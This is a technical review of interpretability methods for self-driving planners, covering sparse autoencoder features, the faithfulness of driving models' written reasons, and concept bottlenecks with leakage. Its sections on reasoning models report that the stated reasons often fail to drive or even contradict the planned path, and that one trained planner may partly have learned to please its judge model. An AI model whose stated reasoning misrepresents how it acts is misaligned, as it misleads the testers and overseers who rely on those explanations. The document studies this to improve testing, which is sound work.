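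If researchers select features on the same scenes they use to measure the benefit, part of the measured benefit will be due to chance. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) avoids this by using one set of inputs for selection and another for evaluation. Motzkus and Bernhard do not say which data they used to choose the three features. A dictionary of 256 features contains about 2.8 million possible sets of three, so some could score well by chance. The two researchers chose features by influence and did not search for the highest score, so the bias may be small, but testing on a separate set of scenes would have settled the question.

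They also describe the test data only as the NAVSIM evaluation dataset, which could mean navtest or navhard. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) reports that navtest has 12,146 recorded scenes, while navhard has 450 and 5,462 continuations. Cao and colleagues discourage reporting the version 2 score on navtest without the second stage, because small differences in procedure affect the results. The 0.593 therefore can't be compared with published scores.

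The component scores suggest another explanation. The single GTRS models that Li and colleagues published stayed in the drivable area in 95% to 98% of the recorded navhard scenes and 89% to 91% of the artificial ones. The version that Motzkus and Bernhard tested did so in 75% of scenes with the unchanged dictionary, and in 88% with the three features switched off. The scenes may differ, but the gap is large. The edit may have repaired damage done by the dictionary, or compensated for a weaker copy of GTRS, rather than corrected a fault in the published planner.

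The edited car is also more cautious, as Motzkus and Bernhard acknowledge. A car that covers less ground in four seconds has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something. In version 2 of the score, progress has 5 of the 16 weight points, so losing 0.10 of it lowers the weighted average by only about 0.03, whereas leaving the drivable area sets the score for the whole scene to zero. A small penalty on fast paths might have produced much the same gain. This would be easy to check, and if true, it would mean that editing the three features in effect just slows the car down.

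Motzkus and Bernhard selected the three features by their effect on the scores and switched them off without saying what any of them represents. The procedure could still help tune a planner, but a tester couldn't use it to explain what the planner had been doing wrong.

### Feature clusters and the route instruction

Gagvani and colleagues started with what the features mean. They trained their autoencoders on the query in SMTS and mostly analyzed the last of the planner's four blocks, just before the planner generates and scores its paths. Of the 384 features there, they kept the 258 that were active in 0.5% to 50% of the validation scenes.

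To group these features, they recorded whether each one was on or off in each of 106,360 scenes and connected any two whose on-off patterns had a correlation of at least 0.35. This produced four clusters, with 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. One was most active when the car was driving straight ahead slowly or standing still, one in fast straight driving, one in slow left turns and one in slow right turns. The clusters are fairly robust. A different grouping method put 94.3% of the features in the same clusters, and the four clusters remained at a stricter correlation threshold of 0.40, although a looser threshold of 0.20 merged nearly all the features into one cluster.

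Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route intent in 98.3% of cases. Accuracy was 99.8% for driving straight, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. Given these figures, between 78% and 89% of the scenes must have been straight driving, so a method that always answered "straight" would have been right that often.

The bigger limitation is that the planner receives the route intent as an input, which goes directly into the query. Recovering it from the query suggests that the autoencoder works, but doesn't show how SMTS processes a scene. The same applies to speed, which separates the two straight clusters, because the query also starts with the car's past motion. None of the four clusters corresponds to a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle.

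Gagvani and colleagues knew of this problem and measured how much the features depend on the image. They ran each of 9,000 validation images with every combination of the three route intents and two artificial motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving steadily at 5.96 m/s. They then used an analysis of variance to attribute the variation in the 54,000 resulting lists of features to the different inputs.

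| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Intent and past motion combined | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image and intent combined | 7.2% |
| Image and past motion combined | 6.9% |
| All three combined | 4.4% |

A combined share measures effects that neither input has by itself. For example, a feature that activates only when the image shows a side street and the instruction is to turn right would contribute to the share for image and intent. The image alone explains 14.3% of the variation, and its combinations with other inputs explain another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds depend only on the instruction and the car's own motion.

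These shares partly reflect how the experiment varied the inputs. In ordinary driving, the instruction is nearly always to go straight, so the image would probably account for more of the variation. An input with a small share can also be decisive. A single red light may change only a few features, but the car still has to stop for it. Still, the result suggests that a feature picked at random from SMTS is more likely to relate to the route or the speed than to the camera image.

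### Editing the image, then the features

Gagvani and colleagues looked for features that respond to particular objects by changing one thing in the camera image while keeping the route intent and past motion the same. An object detector listed what was visible in each of 1,000 scenes. A vision-language model then proposed at most one suitable edit from a fixed list, and an image-editing model made it. For example, a pedestrian could be added only where there was a crosswalk. This produced 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light turned red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign.

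Running the planner on the original and the edited image showed how much each feature changed. In one example, turning a green light red strongly changed a few features, and the planned path went from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path. These comparisons are better evidence than a feature's most active scenes because the original and edited images ideally differ in only one respect.

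The editing model sometimes changed more than that. In one case it put a stop sign in an odd place, distorted the scene and deleted several parked cars, and any of these changes could have affected the features. In another it put a pedestrian on the sidewalk, away from the car's path. Gagvani and colleagues also list as a failure a case where the stop sign was clear but the planned path barely shortened. The edit seems to have worked there, so the planner may have failed to respond to a stop sign, which is potentially the most valuable kind of result for a tester.

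The second half of the test changes the features directly. For each feature, Gagvani and colleagues took the 64 validation scenes in which it was most active and increased its value:

z′ = max(0, z + αs), with α = 0, 0.5, 1 or 2

where s is a step size based on how much the feature varies when it is active. The decoder turned the edited features back into a query, and the planner generated and scored a new set of paths. They measured braking as the average deceleration over the selected path. They only turned features up, because the values cannot be negative, so the experiment does not show what happens when a feature is weakened.

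Some features controlled the planner reliably. Turning up feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes, by 0.7 standard deviations on average at the strongest setting, and changed braking more than it changed the other five measured quantities combined. Feature 326 shifted the path sideways consistently in 95% of scenes. These are the best of 340 features, and Gagvani and colleagues chose them on the same scenes they used to measure the effects. But agreement across 64 scenes is too strong to be explained by selection alone.

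The features' names match their effects less well. Feature 137, the best feature for braking, belongs to the cluster for fast straight driving, which would have misled a tester who relied on the cluster. The mismatch appears across the whole dictionary. Gagvani and colleagues compared each feature's natural association with each driving quantity to the effect of turning the feature up. For braking, the association and the effect had the same direction for 57% of 270 features. For curvature, they agreed for only 40%, so features that normally accompany curved paths more often made the path straighter.

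The central test combines tracing and editing. If a feature becomes more active when a green light turns red, turning up that feature by hand should make the car brake more. Gagvani and colleagues checked this for the features that responded most to a red light, an added stop sign or an added pedestrian. Braking changed in the predicted direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the size of a feature's response to the scene change and the change in braking was r = 0.172.

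Squaring that correlation gives 0.03, so a feature's response to the edited image accounts for about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. How likely 61% agreement is by chance depends on the number of comparisons. With 50, coin flips would produce at least 31 matches about 6% of the time. Gagvani and colleagues describe the agreement as consistently positive but moderate. For testing, it is weak, because a tester who finds the features that respond to a red light still can't predict well which of them would make the car stop.

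The poor match could have several causes. An edit changes many features at once, and their joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. The scenes also differ, because the hand-made changes were made in scenes where each feature was already most active, which may have been far from any traffic light. The test may therefore underestimate how well some individual features work. It is still the fairest test of named features in a driving planner so far, because it measures the response to the image and the effect on the plan in separate experiments.

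### Using the features to choose better paths

Gagvani and colleagues also asked whether the features could improve the planner's scoring head, which often doesn't give the best of the 50 candidate paths the highest score. They left the planner unchanged and trained a small network, the adapter, to predict the error in each candidate's score from the scene's features, the path and the score itself. Adding the predicted error to the original score gives a corrected score.

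| Adapter's information about the scene | Average rank of the chosen path | Reduction in path error |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 16.7 | none |
| Original query | 16.2 | 2.74% |
| Encoder trained from random weights | 16.1 | 2.86% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 15.6 | 3.44% |

A control adapter that receives the original query, without any autoencoder, achieves 80% of the improvement. Another control, with a new encoder of the same size trained only on the scoring task, achieves about the same. The sparse features add 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points to the improvement from these controls. For a planner with an average error of 1.40 m, the whole improvement is about 5 cm, of which about 1 cm comes from the features.

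Such a difference may be real, but distinguishing it from ordinary variation would require repeated training runs. In one example, the corrected planner waited at a red light where the original would have accelerated into the junction, which matters far more than a centimetre of average error. Gagvani and colleagues do not report how often such corrections occurred, or how often the adapter made a safe choice worse. The adapter can also use features that no one has named correctly, so its success is not evidence that the names are right.

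### Combining the two tests

Motzkus and Bernhard show that changing a few features can alter the paths GTRS chooses across a whole benchmark, judging the result by rules about collisions and road edges, but they do not run controlled tests of what the features respond to. Gagvani and colleagues run such tests and include controls for their adapter, but they find that the features that respond to the image predict braking poorly.

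Neither study tried activation patching, which would connect the two most directly, although the 193 pairs of images with a green and a red light are suited to it. A tester could run SMTS on a red-light image for which it plans to stop, set one feature to its value from the paired green-light image, and see whether SMTS still plans to stop. Patching all the features that differ between the two images would show whether the dictionary captures what makes the planner stop. Patching the same number of random features would provide the control that the GTRS study lacks.

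A similar experiment could test whether GTRS uses a car ahead as a substitute for the red light. The tester would edit the lead vehicle out of images with a red light, then restore only feature 58 and check whether GTRS still chooses a path through the light. If the path changed, that would be strong evidence of the substitution. If the traffic-light score changed but the path did not, the correlation would be harmless in those scenes.

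Even these experiments would not show what happens after the first plan, because the car and the scene do not respond to each other in either study. Gagvani and colleagues used only recorded scenes, which they list as a limitation. Motzkus and Bernhard describe improved "closed-loop behavior", but NAVSIM scores a four-second path that the planner cannot revise. Cao and colleagues let other vehicles react by a simple rule on navhard, though not on navtest, while pedestrians still follow the recording.

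This especially matters for an edit that makes a planner more cautious. On the road, the planner would replan several times a second, each time from the slightly lower speed its previous plan produced. These small reductions could add up until the car stops in the middle of a junction, where a following driver doesn't expect it. A score based on a single four-second path would show only a little lost progress.

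## Driving models that state their reasons in words

Gagvani and colleagues needed hundreds of edited images to find which features respond to changes such as a red light. Some vision-language-action models seem quicker to test, because they output a manoeuvre and its reason in words, such as "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps", before they output a path. A tester could collect these sentences for thousands of scenes and look for bad reasons.

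In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) surveyed 171 papers on driving models that reason before they act. According to the survey, the main advantage of reasoning in language is that people can inspect it. They can compare the text with traffic rules, supply corrected examples for training and show it to passengers. Developers also hope that models trained on broad data will generalise better to unfamiliar situations if they reason explicitly. The main weakness, according to the survey, is that the text may not influence the action. A separate planner may produce the path without using the text, even if the text looks like reasoning. A tester who checked such a text would learn little about the driving.

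### From the sentence to the path

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compares four models that connect text and action in different ways. One is Alpamayo-R1, a predecessor of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super.

1. Alpamayo-R1 receives frames from four cameras and the car's recent motion.
2. Its language model, Cosmos-Reason, writes a single sentence, called a chain of causation, that gives the manoeuvre and the reason for it.
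3. A second network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path. It works from the language model's internal state, which reflects the images as well as the sentence.

AutoVLA's language model produces the path without a second network. It writes its reasoning, then generates the path in the same way, as a series of tokens that each stand for a short piece of movement. ORION's language model passes one list of numbers to a planner, which never receives the written text. Manalu and colleagues left out a fifth model, OmniDrive, because its planner does not take the reasoning as an input.

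A tester can therefore sometimes rule out a connection between the sentence and the path by reading the design. Confirming a connection is harder because, in all four models, information from the images can also reach the path without passing through the sentence, so the sentence could be correct and still have no effect on the path.

### Training without the reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, left reasoning out of a model's training to test whether it helps the model plan. They built a dataset of about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives, and trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on it, each without some of the information. The text data in the table are the car's current state, past motion and route, given to the model as written numbers. Scores run from 0 to 100 and cover three seconds of driving. In the closed-loop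 runs, other road users did not react to the car.

| Information used in training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, text data and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.15% |
| Images and text data | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| Text data only | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Images and reasoning, text data without past motion | 82.8 | 87.9 | 5.09% |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.58% |

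Leaving out the reasoning made almost no difference. Leaving out the images also made almost no difference, which suggests that the test is too easy. A blind planner had already done well on nuScenes for the same reason. If a model can score 92.5 without images, the test cannot show whether reasoning would help in scenes that require visual input.

A second experiment by Song and colleagues is more convincing. They mirrored the car's past positions in the text data, so that a car that had been moving left seemed to have been moving right. The planned path switched sides too, but in every output they inspected, the written reasoning still correctly supported the original direction, contradicting the path. The model had been trained with reinforcement learning meant to strengthen the link between the reasoning and the path.

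The way Song and colleagues produced the training texts may have contributed to this. They gave GPT-4.1 the scene and the path the human driver then took, and asked it to explain that path. The driving model therefore learned from explanations that GPT-4.1 wrote after the fact. This training does not require the model's path to depend on its explanation, as long as both match the recording.

They also found that, in the final layer, 27% of the attention during planning went to the text data, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. The share for the reasoning is not small, but Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found that attention is a poor guide to what a plan depends on.

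Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the finished model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The closed-loop score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. This is direct evidence that the decision had little influence on the score, but the decision may still have changed the path, since two quite different paths can both score well.

### Editing the reasons of finished models

Manalu and colleagues measured changes in the path itself. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, put it back and had the model produce a path from the same images. Any change of wording can disturb a language model a little, even if the meaning stays the same. They therefore also gave the model a paraphrase of its own reasoning and subtracted its effect:

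Δ_T(s) = D(a_T(s), a_self(s)) − D(a_paraphrase(s), a_self(s))

Here, s is a scene, T is the kind of edit, a_self is the path the model produces from its unedited reasoning, and D is the distance between two paths. If a reversed decision moves the path by 0.8 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the paired effect is 0.5 m.

The table gives the average effect in metres, where D is the mean distance between corresponding points (ADE). The last column shows how far the path moved when the cameras were blank. DriveLM supplied 799 scenes and PhysicalAI-AV 349, and each test used three random seeds.

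| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Text replaced by filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
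| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning does. Deleting AutoVLA's reasoning moves the path much further than negating its stated decision does. Rewriting ORION's stated decision has no more effect than a paraphrase.

Alpamayo-1.5 behaves more as one would hope, since all three changes to the text's meaning change its path, while deleting the text hardly affects it. According to Manalu and colleagues, it differs from the Alpamayo-R1 they tested only because it had reinforcement learning after its first training, so that step may have strengthened the link between text and path. One pair of models is weak evidence, especially as the same kind of training did not help Song and colleagues' model.

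Even in Alpamayo-1.5, the largest effect is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh, since removing all the images is a far more drastic change than editing a sentence. A more informative comparison is with how far the car's final position would move if the planned path followed the new text. A car at 10 m/s travels 50 m in five seconds if it keeps its speed, but stops after 12.5 m if it brakes at 4 m/s². Switching from driving on to stopping would therefore move the final position by tens of metres. The rewritten decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's final position by 2.1 m on average, although that average also includes small sideways manoeuvres.

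A developer could answer that a car should ignore a false reason. If the text is edited to state that the way is clear while the camera shows a pedestrian, ignoring the text is the safe response. This is a fair defence of the driving, but a developer who makes it can no longer claim that the text determines the action. The experiment could test that claim separately from safety by using scenes where either decision would be safe, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. It would also have to record the direction in which the path moved, because D measures only the distance.

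### Erasing the object named in the reason

Manalu and colleagues then kept the text the same and changed the images. If a model gave a stopped truck as its reason, for example, they erased the truck from every camera view, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They checked the edits by hand and dropped scenes where traces remained, such as the red glare of an erased car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

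The new reasoning never treated the erased object as still present in these cases, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. Testers can treat the object a model names as a hypothesis about what affects its path, then erase the object and see whether the path changes.

The path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a different vehicle, but its path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often such mismatches occurred.

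They did count how often the unedited text and the path agreed. In scenes where the text announced a move to the left or right, they checked whether the path ended on that side.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
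| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo models do no better than chance, but the measure may understate their performance. A car that nudges left around a parked van and then returns to its lane ends up no further left than it started, and if the road bends right, it ends up further right. Alpamayo's sentences are often about such nudges, whereas a 7-metre gap suggests that AutoVLA's are about turns. Comparing each path with the centre of the lane would settle this.

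AutoVLA's text agrees with its path about nine times out of ten, yet reversing the text barely changes the path. The text and the path probably both follow from the same source, such as the driving instruction the model receives. A tester who checked only whether the text matched the driving would have trusted the model whose text has less effect on its path.

### Training for faithful reasons

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can have either property without the other. They used 200 scenes to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, and an annotator judged whether the reasoning fitted each scene. The model's paths often improved even where its reasoning stayed the same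 or got worse.

The strict definition of faithfulness treats reasoning as a chain that runs from the image to a scene description, then a justification, then a manoeuvre such as "turn right", and finally a path. Overwriting any step must change every later step accordingly, and the image must not affect the path by any other route. No practical planner could fully satisfy this, since the words "turn right" do not give the position of the kerb, which the planner needs from the image.

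For training, Foutter and colleagues therefore used a weaker test that needs no interventions. It checks five pairs of items for consistency, namely the four links of the chain plus the justification against the path:

F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

Each R is 1 if the pair is consistent and 0 if it isn't, so one contradiction makes F zero. A smaller model, Pinocchio, learned to make these judgements from Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels. Its balanced accuracy against those labels was 87%, and Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the pair. Reinforcement learning rewarded the planner for consistency as well as for a small path error. The results below come from about 20,000 scenes in Germany, while the training scenes came from the United States.

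| Training | Path error (ADE) | All five pairs consistent | Justification fits path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for path error | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Foutter and colleagues report gains of 4% and 18%, which are the percentage-point differences between the last row and the two rows above it. The improvement over training for path error alone is large, but accuracy is about 15 cm worse. Nearly two in five outputs still contain a contradiction. Gemini also judged the final results, so the planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates as consistent.

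Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model can write a consistent account while computing the path another way. AutoVLA seems to come close to doing this. Repeating Manalu and colleagues' edits on the Pinocchio-trained planner would show whether its text had gained any influence over the path.

They tested the planner on 66 scenes with an inserted hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. The planner recognised the hazard in its reasoning and responded accordingly in 7.6% of scenes, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes against three, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. The low scores matter more than the difference, although none of the models had encountered artificially altered images in training.

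One can also enforce agreement between the model's stated plan and its actions while it is running. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Do What You Say* that a robot arm with a correct written plan to pick up the soup might still reach for the cream cheese. Their method generates several action sequences, simulates the outcome of each, and uses a vision-language model to pick the one that matches the plan. This raised success on familiar tasks by 8%. The text serves as a specification for the action, whether or not it explains how the model works. To use this method, a car would need a simulator that could predict other road users accurately within a fraction of a second.

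### Concepts that the planner has to use

In September 2026, MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published a system in *Nature* called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which reports reasons differently. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, CW-Net sits in the middle of an existing planner and converts the planner's internal state into scores for fixed concepts, such as "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner must use those concepts to choose a path. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions.

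The explanations are therefore tied to the computation by design, which is the main way they differ from Alpamayo's sentences. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and one of the study's senior researchers, draws the same contrast in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* and reports that CW-Net's driving performance differed by less than 1% from that of leading planners. Planners that perform similarly may still reach their decisions differently, so the explanations apply to the planner with CW-Net inserted and not necessarily to the original. The concept scores may also carry information beyond what their names suggest, a general problem with concept bottlenecks like this one.

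Two cases from the road tests show how these explanations can help a tester. In the first, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the team removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" although there was no vehicle. The explanation was wrong about the road, but it correctly showed what the planner was responding to.

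In the second case, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. CW-Net indicated that it had not. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car. A black-box tester would have recorded a series of passes. White-box testing should answer questions such as whether the planner took the cyclist into account, and no study of a driving model's sentences or features has yet produced such a clear example on a real car.

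The evidence is limited, partly because Motional used an older experimental planner with known gaps, which made informative failures easier to find. The experiments also mainly measured whether the explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour. They helped both safety drivers on a test track and participants in a larger online study with scenes from Las Vegas. Better prediction is useful to a person ready to take over, but it doesn't measure how many of a planner's faults the explanations would expose.

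### What studies of robot arms add

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) studied models that control robot arms. Each neuron in certain layers of these models adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state. The researchers worked out which words each list makes more likely, grouped neurons associated with words such as "slow" or "up", and set those neurons to a fixed value while the robot was working.

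In simulation, "fast" groups produced movements 28% larger on average than "slow" groups. On a real arm, the "low" group led to the lowest movements and the "slow" group to the slowest predicted ones, while "high" and "fast" made little difference. Editing randomly chosen neurons also had little effect, which supports the view that the meaning of the neurons mattered. Motzkus and Bernhard's edit of GTRS lacked this control. Adding the same words to the robot's instructions worked less well than editing the neurons.

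Some changes to an instruction affect a model much more than others. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions given to two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and traced the effects through the layers that produce the action. Swapping "left" and "right" had some of the largest effects. Naming an object that was not in the scene had surprisingly little effect, and in GR00T the effect was about as small as that of using a synonym. The models apparently rely on the camera images to decide what to pick up, much as Alpamayo's path depends more on the images than on the sentence.

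They also found that attribution patching, the quick estimate that Motzkus and Bernhard used to rank features, closely matched the effects measured by exact patching in GR00T (r = 0.95) but hardly matched them at all in π0.5 (r = 0.09). Testers would therefore have to check the estimate against exact patching for every new driving model.

Little else carries over directly to cars. The robots followed instructions written by people and did not have to act on reasons they had written themselves. Häon and colleagues tested only pick-and-place tasks, and found that the meaning of a neuron group can shift between models and tasks. "Slow" can also mean careful in one case and stuck in another, and the difference matters more for a car at a junction than for a robot at a table. A direction for speed also does not help a tester find out whether a car has recognised a red light.

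The experimental design is easier to transfer. Like the two robot models, Alpamayo combines a language model with a separate action expert, so researchers could patch the sentence's activations separately from those of the images. For example, they could take a scene in which the car stops for a pedestrian, replace only the sentence's activations with those from a matching scene without the pedestrian, and check whether the car still stops. This would measure the sentence's influence without inserting false text.

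## Networks built or monitored so that their decisions can be constrained

A tester who finds a fault in a finished network can't always correct it. Switching off features, as Motzkus and Bernhard did in GTRS, changes which paths the planner tends to choose but rules none of them out. Developers can plan for constraints earlier by training the network to base its decisions on quantities people can check, or by keeping the controller small enough to understand. They can also leave the network unchanged and add a monitor that hands control to another system when the activations look wrong.

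### Training a concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each neuron stands for a named property, such as "red light" or "vehicle close ahead". All the information used for the decision has to pass through it. CW-Net, the system from MIT and Motional, contains one. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide such a network into a part g that computes the concepts from the image x, and a part f that computes the output from the concepts:

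output = f(g(x))

They compare several ways of training it. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels and f learns from the true labels. In sequential training, f learns from g's predictions, including the wrong ones. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

output error + λ × concept error

With a small λ, the network can bend the concepts towards whatever helps the output.

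Suppose f computes the planned speed in metres per second as 12 − 11r − 5v, where r is the score for a red light and v the score for a close vehicle. At a red light with no traffic, g gives r = 0.1 and v = 0, so the planned speed is 10.9 m/s. The tester changes r to 1 and reruns f, which gives 1 m/s. The fault must therefore lie in g, which missed the light. This restores some of the module-level testing that end-to-end models lost. If every concept is either 0 or 1, a tester can run f on all combinations. With 21 concepts there are about 2.1 million, which a computer can easily run.

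Koh and colleagues found that networks with the bottleneck lost little accuracy. On knee X-ray grading, joint training gave a slightly smaller error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441). On bird identification, the error rate rose from 17.5% for an ordinary network to 19.9% with joint training and about 24% with the other two methods.

### Concepts for steering and following distance

*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to driving. Its concepts are 643 short scene descriptions taken from GPT-3.5 and the nuScenes dataset. CLIP, a pretrained network that matches images with text, scores how well each camera frame fits each description, so nobody has to label the concepts. A second network uses these scores over time to predict the steering angle or the gap to the vehicle ahead.

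The table gives average errors on Comma2k19, which is mostly highway driving, and on nuScenes. Gaps are in metres.

| Image information | Steering, Comma2k19 | Gap, Comma2k19 | Steering, nuScenes | Gap, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet features, no concepts | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| Vision transformer features, no concepts | 0.06 | 5.23 | 3.75 | 1.31 |
| All 643 concepts | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
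| 100 concepts chosen at random | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Concepts made highway steering worse and gap prediction mostly better. The errors vary so irregularly that unstable training probably explains some of the differences. With 48 concepts, the gap error on nuScenes was only 2 cm. Scene descriptions are unlikely to supply such precision. It more likely comes from the recent speed, steering angle and gap, which the second network also receives as numbers.

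This second route weakens the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues point out that a tester can't study a concept in isolation if other information can reach the output without passing through the concepts. Overwriting "a car in the lane ahead" might change little because the recent gap still shows where the car is. Echterhoff and colleagues leave overwriting concepts to future work. The concepts were also often wrong. Crowdworkers who judged the top three concepts for short videos accepted all three in only 23% of judgements for nuScenes and 19% for Comma2k19.

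### Leakage

A concept score can carry information that its name doesn't suggest. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this leakage with handwritten digits. They trained a network to decide whether a digit is odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed all fours and fives from the data. Both concepts were therefore always false, so the network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

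A score is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how closely an image resembles a 4, so small differences between low scores reveal a good deal about the digit. A driving network could likewise use the difference between "red light" scores of 0.02 and 0.03 to convey that the road is wet. A tester who overwrote the score would unknowingly erase that information.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 does not necessarily prevent leakage, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry more information than one would expect. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose leakage, since *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that it does not directly affect performance. To check for it directly, the paper proposes training one simple classifier to predict the output from the true concept labels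 and another to predict it from the network's concept scores. If the second does better, the scores contain information that the labels do not.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in an image classifier whose label-free bottleneck also uses continuous scores, but no sign of leakage in the design it proposes. Concept Gridlock is built on the label-free approach, so it probably leaks too.

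Leakage is likely in CW-Net too, because of how it was built. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), an earlier account of the system, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues describe starting with a planner that scored 146 candidate paths. They replaced its last layer with a classifier for eight or ten concepts, followed by a new scoring layer, and left the rest unchanged. Training gave equal weight to matching the concept labels and imitating the original planner.

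CW-Net drove almost exactly like the original planner, although its concepts were inaccurate, with an average F1 score of 0.31 and a score of practically zero for "close to cyclist". Such inaccurate concepts seem unlikely to reproduce the planner's choices so closely through their named meanings alone. A label such as "close to a traffic light" also applies equally to every candidate path in a scene, so it can help rank the paths only if its score varies between them for some other reason. The scoring layer may instead rely on the concepts for steering and speed, which do differ between paths. Rounding all the concept scores and repeating the driving test would show how much the planner depends on information leaked through their exact values.

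In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that developers should not try to eliminate leakage completely, because any real list of concepts is incomplete and a network confined to it will make avoidable mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that some leakage is compatible with overwriting if training also minimises the output error when all the concepts have their true values. The argument is good for a bird classifier but less convincing for a safety constraint, because Espinosa Zarlenga accepts as legitimate but does not address the concerns that leakage may encourage shortcuts and make overwriting less reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

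### The right decision from the wrong concept

A concept can also mean something different from its name. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car with a fixed rule to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If training checks only the decision, the network may activate "red light" for pedestrians as well. The car still stops correctly every time, but its explanation is wrong.

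The mistake becomes dangerous when the rule changes. Suppose an emergency vehicle may pass a red light if no pedestrian is on the road. If the network registers a pedestrian as a red light, its "pedestrian" concept stays inactive and the vehicle drives on. A formal proof that the vehicle stops whenever that concept is active would not prevent this.

Labelling the concepts is the natural solution, but the labels have to be correct. BDD-OIA, a set of real driving images, has labels for 21 concepts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports that networks can confuse pedestrians with red lights on this dataset because both lead to the correct decision to stop. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) shows two BDD-OIA images with people crossing the street, but only one is labelled "pedestrian". In the other, the car stopped because of a red light,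 so the annotators did not label the pedestrians. A network that learned these labels perfectly would detect only pedestrians who had caused a stop, which is much less useful to a tester than detecting all pedestrians.

### Readable maps and localised features

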